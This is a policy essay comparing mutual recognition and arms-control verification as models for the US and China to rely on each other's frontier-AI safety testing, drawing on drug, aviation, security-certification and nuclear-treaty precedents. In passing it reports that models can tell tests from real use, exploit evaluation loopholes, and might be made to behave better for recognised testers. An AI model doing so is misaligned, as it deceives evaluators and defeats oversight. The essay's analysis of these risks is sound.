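# Mutual Recognition and Verification in US–China Relations on Frontier AI

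## What do mutual recognition and arms control each assume about the other government?

Mutual recognition and arms control are two ways for a government to deal with a danger that arises under another government's authority. In mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's rules, tests or certificates in place of its own. Governments that trust each other's regulators use it in trade policy to spare exporters a second round of testing. In arms control, rivals agree to limits on weapons, and each insists on some way to check for itself that the other complies. Both models bear on artificial intelligence because companies in the United States and China build highly capable AI systems, and each government has reason to care how carefully the other country tests its systems.

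### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, and the dangers it reviews include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A safety assessment is a structured test or review of a model for specified dangers like these. The developer, a government body or an outside evaluator may carry it out. In an uplift study, for example, the evaluator compares how far people get on a task with the model's help and how far others get with only the internet.

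In trade, the home regulator is the authority where a product is made, and the host regulator is the authority where it is sold or used. Normally the host's rules apply. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the host country to the home country, always on agreed conditions, which is why they call it "managed". Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, defines it more simply as each regulator accepting the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own. This is attractive to AI companies because they face many overlapping requirements. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found that AI rules and standards have multiplied to the point where firms are unsure which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their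 compliance.

Equivalence is a finding that a foreign rule or system, though different, gives the same level of protection. The European Union's test is whether two countries' laws serve the same protective objective, even if their details differ (Pelkmans, 2012, *Mutual Recognition*). Conformity assessment shows whether something meets a stated requirement, through testing, inspection or certification.

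The word "verification" has two meanings. BSI, the British standards body, lists it among the routine functions of conformity assessment, next to testing and inspection. In arms control, it means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, without relying on that party's word. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume that one party is actively trying to hide what it does, and they count as verification only methods that could directly detect the hidden activity. Some of those methods, such as satellite imagery, can be used from outside the suspected state, while others, such as inspections of data centres, need its permission.

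### Recognising a rule, a result or a laboratory

A government that agrees to "recognise" foreign approvals could be agreeing to quite different things, which the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers separately.

One thing a government can recognise is another country's rule. Under the agreement, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations meet the objectives of their own. Suppose country A requires uplift studies on biological weapons, while country B requires a team of specialists to try to extract dangerous instructions from the model. If B recognises A's rule, B accepts uplift studies as equivalent to its own test.

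B can also recognise A's test results, keeping its own rule but accepting a report from A that the model satisfies it. Nicolaidis and Shaffer stress that this is separate from recognising A's rule, since a laboratory in A can test products against B's requirements. Many mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), the treaties or arrangements that apply mutual recognition to named sectors, go no further than this. Pelkmans notes that the agreements promoted through the World Trade Organization cover only conformity assessment, and that governments have found even these hard to make work.

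The last is the testing body. B can decide that a laboratory in A is competent and accept whatever that laboratory certifies from then on. The trade agreement provides for consultations about the laboratory's "adequate and enduring technical competence", and it allows B to accept results from designated bodies only. The competence has to endure because B is accepting results it has not yet seen.

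Recognising another government's rule requires a different kind of trust from recognising its test results. Government B can read government A's rule and decide that it is sound without believing anything A says about a particular model. A test result is a factual claim about something that happened in A's territory, so B must either believe it or find a way to check it. A distrustful government might therefore recognise a rival's rule fairly comfortably and still refuse every certificate issued under it.

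### One model, approved in A and offered in B

Imagine a developer in country A that has finished a new frontier model and wants to sell access to it in country B. A's regulator has a designated laboratory test the model for the dangers that A's law names, and then issues a certificate. (The example runs somewhat ahead of practice. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management for frontier AI was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law.)

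Under mutual recognition, B does most of its work before the model exists. Its officials compare A's rules with their own, assess the competence of A's laboratories and set the conditions for acceptance. When the certificate arrives, B confirms that it is genuine and covers the version on offer, then lets the model onto the market without repeating the tests. B can still make spot checks, which the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* expressly permits, but it does not need to make one before admitting the model.

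Now suppose that A and B are rivals who have agreed that neither will allow wide deployment of a powerful model until someone has evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as an example of what states might want to verify. In the paper's terms, which come from computer security, A is the "Prover", which tries to show that it has complied, and B is the "Verifier". A presents the same certificate as before, but B now treats it as only a declaration, a claim that still needs proof.

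Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name the main difficulties in evaluating another country's model. The evaluating country has to know that it is testing the right model and not a less dangerous copy. The procedure has to be secure for both countries, which is difficult because the access needed to confirm compliance may also expose secrets that the evaluating country could exploit. The tests also have to be effective, which can't be assumed while the science of evaluation is so young.

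Even perfect answers to these questions would cover only the models that A has declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could have flawless tests and still not know about hidden models it should be testing. So B also wants evidence that A has no hidden models. If B cannot get enough evidence of either kind, it gives A no credit for the certificate and may well decline to sign the agreement.

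B does have one easy check, because it can buy access to the model on sale there and run its own tests. Baker and colleagues explain why this is not enough. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers, perhaps from their questions or internet addresses, and have the model behave better for them. B also learns little from outside tests about how the developer trained the model. Most importantly, B cannot test systems that A uses privately, for example in a large cyberattack or disinformation operation. Product recognition deals with things that cross a border, but the AI system that most worries a rival may never leave A.

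### Four points of difference

| | Mutual recognition | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose word does B believe? | That of A's regulator and its designated laboratories | Nobody's, without evidence that B can check |
| What would A gain by cheating? | Some extra sales, at the risk of losing easy access for its other exporters | A lead in something that B has agreed to hold back |
| What would deception cost B? | Harm from an unsafe product until B removes it from the market | Possibly B's security, plus whatever B gave up by complying |
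| What can B do when it finds out? | Stop accepting A's certificates and test for itself | Leave the agreement, retaliate, or appeal to other states |

Both arrangements can combine a government's own word with outside checks, since mutual recognition leaves room for spot checks and arms control usually starts from declarations. They differ in how B treats missing evidence. Under mutual recognition, B accepts A's word, as it agreed to do, whereas under arms control B counts the missing evidence against A. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with verification can itself be a presumptive sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

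A false certificate for an ordinary product mostly benefits one company, and A's government has little reason to protect that company if doing so hurts all its other exporters. With frontier AI, the state itself could benefit from cheating. Baker and colleagues expect governments to resist limits on their own AI if they cannot trust others to accept the same limits, because limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and Thiergart also see a substantial risk of defection, because some governments may benefit from breaking the agreement.

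The harm from being deceived matters even in ordinary trade law. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, an importing country may be only as strict as it needs to be for "adequate confidence" that a product conforms, taking account of the risks if it does not. The preamble also preserves each country's right to protect its essential security interests. So B may reasonably ask for more assurance about a model that could help someone build a weapon than about a toaster, even when A is a close ally. Between rivals, deception could do harm in two ways. Baker and colleagues write that if one state takes care with its own AI and another does not, the careful state may face the same hazards from the other's systems and will also have weakened its own AI industry.

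A host regulator can respond to a breach by closing its own market. A party to an arms control agreement has no equivalent power, and detecting a breach does not stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear non-proliferation commitments, refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the United Nations Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them. Early detection therefore matters far more in arms control. Wasil and colleagues want a warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, whereas a product regulator that learns of a defect late can usually still order a recall.

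Frontier AI can fall under both mutual recognition and arms control, because the same model can be a subscription service for office workers and an asset in a military rivalry. B might reasonably accept A's certificate for the first use and disregard it for the second.

### Competence and intentions

Trusting another country's regulator involves two separate beliefs, one about competence and one about intentions. The first is that the regulator's staff know how to test a model and catch what a good tester would catch. The second is that the government behind the regulator wants the result reported truthfully and would not tell the laboratory to leave something out.

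The usual procedures for mutual recognition mostly produce evidence of competence. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* treats accreditation against international guides as an indication that a laboratory is competent. Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that regulators come to trust each other's practices more easily when they work under common standards and procedures. That is plausible among partners, who can usually assume the other government is acting in good faith. But accreditation cannot show what a laboratory would do if its country's security services gave it orders.

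A rival may have excellent laboratories and a government that B has good reason to doubt. More skill does not help B here and could hurt, since people who can run an evaluation well also know how to make a false one look convincing. If an ally is honest but its testers are not very good, B can train them or repeat their tests until the testers improve. Doubts about intentions are harder to resolve, because B needs evidence that the other government could not have shaped.

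Every regulator's competence to evaluate frontier AI is in question. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An honest regulator could therefore certify a dangerous model by mistake. This gives allies reason to be careful about recognition, and rivals face the further problem that one government may be unable to tell the other's honest mistake from a lie.

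A government can doubt the other side's intentions without being certain that it will cheat. If it were certain, it would have little reason to negotiate. The usual position is "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the proverb to argue that AI agreements between competitors may need monitoring like that of the START nuclear treaties, which required intensive checks by both sides. Intentions can also vary with the subject. A government that would lie about its military systems might report truthfully on whether a public chatbot helps terrorists make a pathogen, since it doesn't want that to happen either.

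Much of the writing on AI verification starts from the arms control premise. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, suggest reading their work as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and they assume that the states are well resourced and will try to evade the checks. The first question to settle is whether that premise fits the United States and China on frontier AI, or whether some form of recognition fits better. The second is whether either country could rely on part of the other's safety assessments without intrusive verification, meaning access to the other's sites, staff, hardware or confidential records.

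## How do allies come to accept each other's regulators?

Allies check each other more than the phrase "mutual recognition" suggests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audited the drug inspectorates of every European Union country before it would rely on all of them, and it still reserves the right to inspect any European drug factory itself. The FDA's auditors wanted to know whether European inspectors did their job well enough for the FDA to stop repeating their inspections, whereas arms control inspectors look for breaches of an agreement.

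Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is subjective and exists between particular people, such as two officials who have worked together for years. Confidence is placed in institutions and rests on knowing how the other country's system works and how it is likely to behave. A host regulator always needs some trust because it never sees everything its counterpart does. Monitoring reduces how much it needs, and regular exchange between the two sets of officials helps them trust each other more. Allies can therefore treat checking as an ordinary part of a good relationship rather than as an accusation.

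### How governments manage recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer identify four things that two governments can adjust to keep recognition "managed". The governments can set how similar their systems must be before recognition starts. They can decide how automatic it is, for instance whether the host must accept a foreign test report or still makes the final decision. They can limit recognition to certain products, activities or customers. And they can agree on guarantees for afterwards, such as mutual monitoring, dispute settlement and a way to withdraw. Strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another. A host that doubts whether its partner's rules are equivalent might begin with a narrow range of products, or keep a test of its own, and loosen these limits once it has seen how the partner regulates in practice.

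After comparing the two sets of rules, the host typically audits the partner's regulator, preferably by watching its staff at work, to check that it enforces its rules. Recognition begins with a limited scope. The regulators then exchange inspection reports and warn each other of rule changes, since the audit only establishes equivalence at the time it was done. Safeguard clauses let the host deal with a problem case without ending the whole arrangement. As a last resort, either side can usually withdraw, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the "nuclear option". They add that withdrawal may be hard to carry out once technology has opened a market, as with satellite television, which a government could hardly stop its citizens from watching.

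The European Union has taken recognition furthest, starting from a 1979 court case about crème de cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur. Germany barred it because it contained 15 to 20 per cent alcohol, and German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent. The European Court of Justice held that a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be free to enter the others, and the European Commission extended this "Cassis de Dijon principle" to goods in general. But the court still allowed national rules that were necessary for purposes such as public health and consumer protection, and it sided with the importing country in several later cases, as Nicolaïdis recounts in a chapter of *EU Law Stories* (Nicola and Davies, 2017). In one of them, France could keep out German woodworking machines because they were designed for better-trained German workers and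 were more dangerous when French workers used them.

In Europe, a court and a commission also enforce mutual recognition. Verdier thinks mutual recognition in finance alone would not justify building such institutions elsewhere, so he expects arrangements outside Europe to be mostly bilateral, with each government enforcing the agreement for itself.

### The 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union

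The first large transatlantic attempt covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether electronic devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational craft, medical devices and drug-factory inspections. *Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) reports that expectations were high. But the agreement required much less than the Cassis principle, since the text of the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* did not generally oblige either side to accept the other's standards. Instead, after a transitional period for building confidence, laboratories on each side would test products against the other side's rules.

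Even this required new institutions. Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that European officials doubted that American regulators could vouch for the country's many uncoordinated testing laboratories, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme to oversee them.

Recognition worked best in telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. Telecommunications companies wanted it, and the American regulator adapted by letting private laboratories certify new equipment, which only the regulator had done before. NIST is still the American notifying authority for both sectors, so it nominates US laboratories for European acceptance.

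The electrical safety part of the agreement stalled. American manufacturers had little to gain from it because they could already sell in Europe without an outside laboratory's certificate, while European manufacturers needed one to sell in the United States. The laboratories that the US workplace safety agency had already approved did not want new competitors. With nobody at home pressing it to act, the agency was slow to accept European laboratories, and by May 2002 the trade press was reporting that the EU was about to pull out of this part of the agreement.

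The sectors under the FDA had a different problem. American trade officials had pushed for the agreement, but the FDA had to carry it out and would have to answer to the public if a foreign inspector missed something. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that both the FDA and the workplace safety agency obstructed the agreement where they thought it might compromise their missions. A recognition agreement accomplishes little unless the regulators who have to carry it out agree to it.

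The European Commission reviewed its experience with mutual recognition in 2004 and concluded that the "traditional" kind of agreement, in which each side keeps its own rules, had proved unattainable. Laboratories had to master two sets of rules, and companies still paid for two sets of tests. The Commission now preferred agreements based on equivalent or common standards. Governments that test frontier AI models for different dangers, or by different methods, would face the same duplication.

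### Auditing the inspectors of drug factories

The EU and the US never fully implemented the 1998 provisions on drug factories, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). As a first step in their second attempt, the EU invited the FDA in September 2014 to observe its internal audits of national inspectorates. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), American officials assessed each country separately because EU law leaves its members some discretion in how they apply it. They followed the auditors through a checklist of 78 indicators and watched the national inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then did its own review of each country's conflict-of-interest policies, sample inspection reports, training records, inventory of factories and operating procedures.

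The FDA assessed whether each authority was "capable". A capable authority has the legal power to inspect, enough resources, trained inspectors, ethical handling of conflicts of interest, and the means to act against bad drugs. Its procedures do not have to be identical to the FDA's.

The EU had only one agency to assess, the FDA. It restarted its assessment in 2014, with the British medicines regulator leading the European team from 2015, according to the trade report *MRA: FDA now recognizes EU Inspectorates in 8 of 28 countries*. It accepted the FDA in mid-2017. The FDA recognised its first eight European countries on 1 November 2017 and added the rest in batches. It recognised Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July, four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have ended, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. Agence Europe's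 *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the whole American assessment at five years. The two close allies took 21 years from their first agreement to rely fully on each other's routine inspections of factories making ordinary human medicines.

They also had to trust each other with confidential information. Inspection reports can contain details of how a company makes its drugs, and Congress did not allow the FDA to share certain trade secrets with foreign governments without the company's written consent until 2012. The FDA must first certify that the other government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them, and must obtain a written promise that it will. So the FDA had to be confident that European inspectors did good work and that European governments would not leak what American inspectors had found. Rivals would find it at least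 as hard to trust each other with secrets as to trust each other's inspectors.

Under mutual recognition, each side uses the facts in the other's reports but decides for itself what action to take, and each may still inspect in the other's territory at any time. The FDA also distinguishes routine inspections from those connected with approving a particular drug, which it says it will share and use only after each side has thoroughly reviewed the other's programme.

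The scope of the EU–US mutual recognition agreement has grown slowly. EMA reports that the agreement has covered veterinary medicines since May 2023, and that in May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the European authorities responsible for them. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in third countries, case by case. As of June 2026, the agreement still did not cover human vaccines or medicines made from human plasma.

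### A securities arrangement that went unused

In August 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Australian authorities agreed to consider exempting each other's stock exchanges and brokers from their own registration requirements. Verdier treats this as the main example of recognition without a common institution. The regulators had compared their systems in broad terms and found them similar enough. They promised to tell each other about material changes, to repeat the comparison at least every five years, and to share confidential information about the firms they exempted. Either side could leave on 60 days' notice.

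The SEC also limited the scope of the arrangement. Australian brokers could deal only with "qualified" American investors, meaning financial institutions, and companies or individuals with at least $25 million in investments. The SEC kept its power to act against fraud.

On paper, the arrangement had nearly everything that managed recognition requires, but the regulators had granted no exemptions by early 2011, when Verdier wrote. The financial crisis had turned attention towards stricter regulation at home, and several of the programme's supporters had left the SEC. Verdier also points to weak demand, since large American brokers could already do business in many foreign markets without the programme. By contrast, issuers readily used Australia's agreement with New Zealand on securities offerings. It took effect in June 2008, and by October 2009 Australian issuers had used it 211 times and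 New Zealand issuers six times.

Verdier concludes that bilateral recognition works best between countries with developed markets, similar aims and similarly capable regulators. He doubts that it works well as a way for one country to raise another's standards, because the second country has an incentive to take the market access and neglect the promised improvements, and no independent body would detect the neglect.

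### Recognising tests of computer security

Computer security resembles frontier AI more closely than drug manufacturing or stockbroking does, because defence ministries buy some of the products and a thorough tester learns where a product is weak. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body, often part of the government's cybersecurity agency, issues the certificate. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed in 1998 to accept one another's certificates, and the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement now includes about 30 countries.

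The members accept certificates only up to a certain depth of evaluation. The standard has seven assurance levels, from basic functional testing at level 1 to formal mathematical verification of the design at level 7. The members at first recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2 and kept level 4 only for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce and compare. Such a profile is a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one type of product. A smaller group of European countries recognises higher levels for smart cards and some similar devices under the SOG-IS agreement.

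Even after 16 years of experience with each other, the members chose to accept less on the basis of a foreign certificate alone. Deeper evaluations depend more on the tester's skill and judgement, so they are harder for an outsider to assess from the paperwork. Writing the test together reduces that problem.

A country that wants others to accept its certificates must also first let experts from existing members observe its certification body at work. The arrangement provides for further assessments about every five years.

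The arrangement also makes an exception for national security. A member may decline to recognise even a close ally's certificate when it is considering the product for protecting classified information, though only for that use. A government could accept a German certificate for a firewall in its agriculture ministry and still insist on its own evaluation before using the same firewall to protect classified information in its defence ministry.

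### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had come to rely on one another much more, especially on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the FAA certified an American aircraft, other authorities usually approved it after a limited review of their own. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed 19 days later.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Foreign authorities would normally have followed the FAA, the regulator in the country that designed the aircraft. But China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and EASA did so on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13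 March, after most of the world had.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In October 2019 the panel reported that the certification documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so foreign regulators who thought they were relying on a government agency were largely relying on the manufacturer for this system.

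In April 2019, EASA told the FAA that EASA would approve the design changes to the 737 MAX itself and carry out its own, broader review of the aircraft. Its pilots test-flew the plane in September 2020. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX back into service in November 2020, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and set some conditions of their own. Both, for example, allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a distracting false stall warning. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would also involve itself more closely in later American projects.

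EASA doubted how well the FAA supervised Boeing and how independent of Boeing it was, but it did not need to think that the American government had lied to it. Years of close cooperation had not revealed the weakness before the two crashes did. The transatlantic aviation agreement survived, with Europeans doing more of the checking themselves. Managed recognition makes this kind of partial retreat possible, though in this case it came only after the crashes.

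### Does recognition lead to a race to the bottom?

Critics of recognition worry that it rewards lax regulation. If every host country must accept every home regulator's approval, companies can seek out the least demanding regulator, and other governments may lower their standards to keep business at home.

Nicolaïdis (1997), in *Balancing benefits and costs*, argues that there is little concrete evidence of a race to lower standards, and that the prediction of one rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a regulator gains by relaxing its rules whenever another does. But a regulator may care more about safety than about a small loss of competitiveness, and customers may prefer products from a country known for strict testing. The second is that regulators would relax their rules if they stood to gain. But they deal with each other repeatedly and can usually see what the others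 are doing, so any advantage would be short-lived. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt (2007), in *Mutual Recognition on "Trial"*, add that standards did not seem to fall in the parts of the European market that had already adopted recognition.

That evidence is reassuring mainly about managed mutual recognition. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt stress that European governments had combined recognition with minimum common standards, monitoring and some remaining powers for the host country. In 2004, the year ten countries joined the EU, the European Commission proposed a version for services with far fewer of these safeguards. The "Polish plumber" became a symbol of Western European fears about cheap labour and weak rules, and the final law omitted the principle of mutual recognition from its text.

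Iceland is a harder case for defenders of recognition. It had about 320,000 people and no large financial market, but its membership of the European Economic Area let its banks take deposits across Europe under Icelandic supervision. When the banks failed in 2008, Verdier writes, the claims of British and Dutch depositors exceeded the reserves of Iceland's deposit insurance fund by several orders of magnitude. The case showed that a home regulator can let banks build up risks whose cost falls mostly on foreigners, and that even Europe's institutions may fail to stop it. It was not quite a race to the bottom, because other governments did not lower their standards to match Iceland's.

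Nicolaïdis wrote in 1997 that when a failure in one country harms people in others, governments usually have good reason to agree on common standards first, and to set them close to those of the strictest country. The worst dangers of frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons, could harm people in other countries in this way.

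## How do rivals verify each other, and why is it rare?

In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. This definition covers both a treaty that scraps missiles and a hotline between two capitals. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that rivals can sign such agreements without trusting each other, as long as each believes the other also gains.

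Even so, agreements are few. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, as at Versailles, so voluntary deals between rivals are even rarer.

### From declaration to response

The most elaborate verification systems between rivals come from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use.

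Verification under both treaties began with each side declaring what missiles it had and where it kept them, which gave inspectors a list to check. If Russia declares ten missiles at a base and inspectors count eleven, they have found a discrepancy that the count alone would not have revealed. Under New START, the two governments exchanged data twice a year, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, and notified each other of changes in between.

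Each side then compared the declaration with what it could see from outside. National technical means, a state's own ways of watching another from a distance, include satellites and the radars that track missile tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under some treaties the superpowers used only satellites and, presumably, spies. New START forbade either side to interfere with the other's technical means. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and the INF missiles were small enough to move at night on mobile launchers.

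On-site inspections filled these gaps. The INF Treaty let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Inspectors also watched the destruction of the banned missiles and kept a permanent post at the gate of one missile factory in each country. New START allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could first cover the warheads to hide their design. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports that the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over ten years.

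The evidence is sometimes ambiguous, and these treaties had no independent judge to settle disputes. The two sides took them to a joint commission, which under New START had to meet at least twice a year. If the talks failed, each government decided for itself whether the other had broken the treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars. The Soviet government insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

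Finally, the injured side has to respond. The obvious punishment is to leave the treaty, but then the injured side also loses the treaty's benefits. Egel and Vaynman observe that the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty despite the radar, and negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was still unresolved.

The INF Treaty ended in a similar dispute. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right to send inspectors. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

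Verification under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Both sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to stay within the limits. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, the State Department detected no Russian breakout but reported three times in a row that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024. The United States could still observe launchers by satellite, but it needed inspectors to count warheads.

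New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not formally reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Trump administration wanted a new agreement and hoped to bring China into talks, but China's disarmament ambassador refused to take part "at this stage". In late September the Kremlin was still calling talks with Washington "long overdue" (The News International, 2026, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*). The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Russian state media (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

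### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, given that arms races are expensive and both sides could usually gain by holding back and sharing the savings. They argue that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a government that wants to prove its good behaviour can let the other side look.

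In their model, government A can arm and government B, again the one checking, tries to stop it. In each period A decides whether to work on a new weapon. The work costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, B still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Without a deal, A arms, and B either tolerates it or makes a costly response, such as building up its own forces or going to war. Under a deal, A refrains, and in return B gives A better terms in their other disputes as long as B doesn't catch A cheating.

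The most that B can afford to offer is *S*, the total that both sides save by avoiding the arms race or war. Let *G* be how much better off A would be with the weapon than if B caught and punished it. Ignoring the discount for time, A keeps the deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

The right side is A's expected gain from one period of cheating. The left side is A's expected loss, which is the reward multiplied by the chance that B finds out, either because the weapon appears or because monitoring detects the work.

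Suppose, for illustration, that a year's work on the weapon costs A 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the weapon is worth 60 to A, and the deal saves the two sides 10. A year of cheating then brings A an expected gain of 5, and the deal holds only if B would detect the work at least 44 per cent of the time. If B can do that with its own satellites and spies, the two can sign what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed deal", with no inspections. If B would detect the work only 30 per cent of the time, A has to allow monitoring.

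But inspectors looking for one weapon also see other things, such as how well A guards its bases or how its other weapons work. Beyond some level of openness, B would gain more from using this knowledge to attack or out-arm A than from keeping the deal, so A will refuse to open up that far. Suppose A reaches that limit when B's chance of detecting the weapon is 60 per cent. An "open deal" is then possible with any inspections that give B a chance between 44 and 60 per cent. If the weapon were worth 100 to A instead of 60, B would need an 89 per cent chance of detecting it. A could still safely allow only 60 per cent, so no deal would be possible.

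Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without it the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, because A could open up until B was satisfied. So a deal fails only if B worries that A will cheat and also can't credibly promise not to use what its inspectors see. This result assumes that A can make only modest progress between observations, which is a less safe assumption for a fast-moving technology.

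The minimum rises when a weapon is small, quick to build or similar to something civilian. It also depends on how strict the limit is. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when there are supposed to be none. The maximum falls when the weapon is kept near other secrets, as it is on a military base or in a country that conceals most of its affairs. A third party could ease the problem by inspecting A and telling B only whether A had complied, but both governments would have to believe that it was honest and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it.

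### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it had something to hide. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, which the Americans later captured, suggest that he was also worried about his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The most disputed sites included his palaces and the security office responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him, so an inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have exposed his personal security arrangements.

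Coe and Vaynman believe that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to know, since the US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have stopped once it was sure he had no weapons. The case is more convincing as a warning against treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, with no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could easily detect them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so other governments would have needed inspectors to know which it was making. France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament. Britain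 refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

The INF Treaty is the best test, because the same two rivals failed to agree and then succeeded a few years later. In the first round of talks (1980–1983), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some in Washington called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

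One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister, as Coe and Vaynman recount in their appendix. The Soviets remained wary, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

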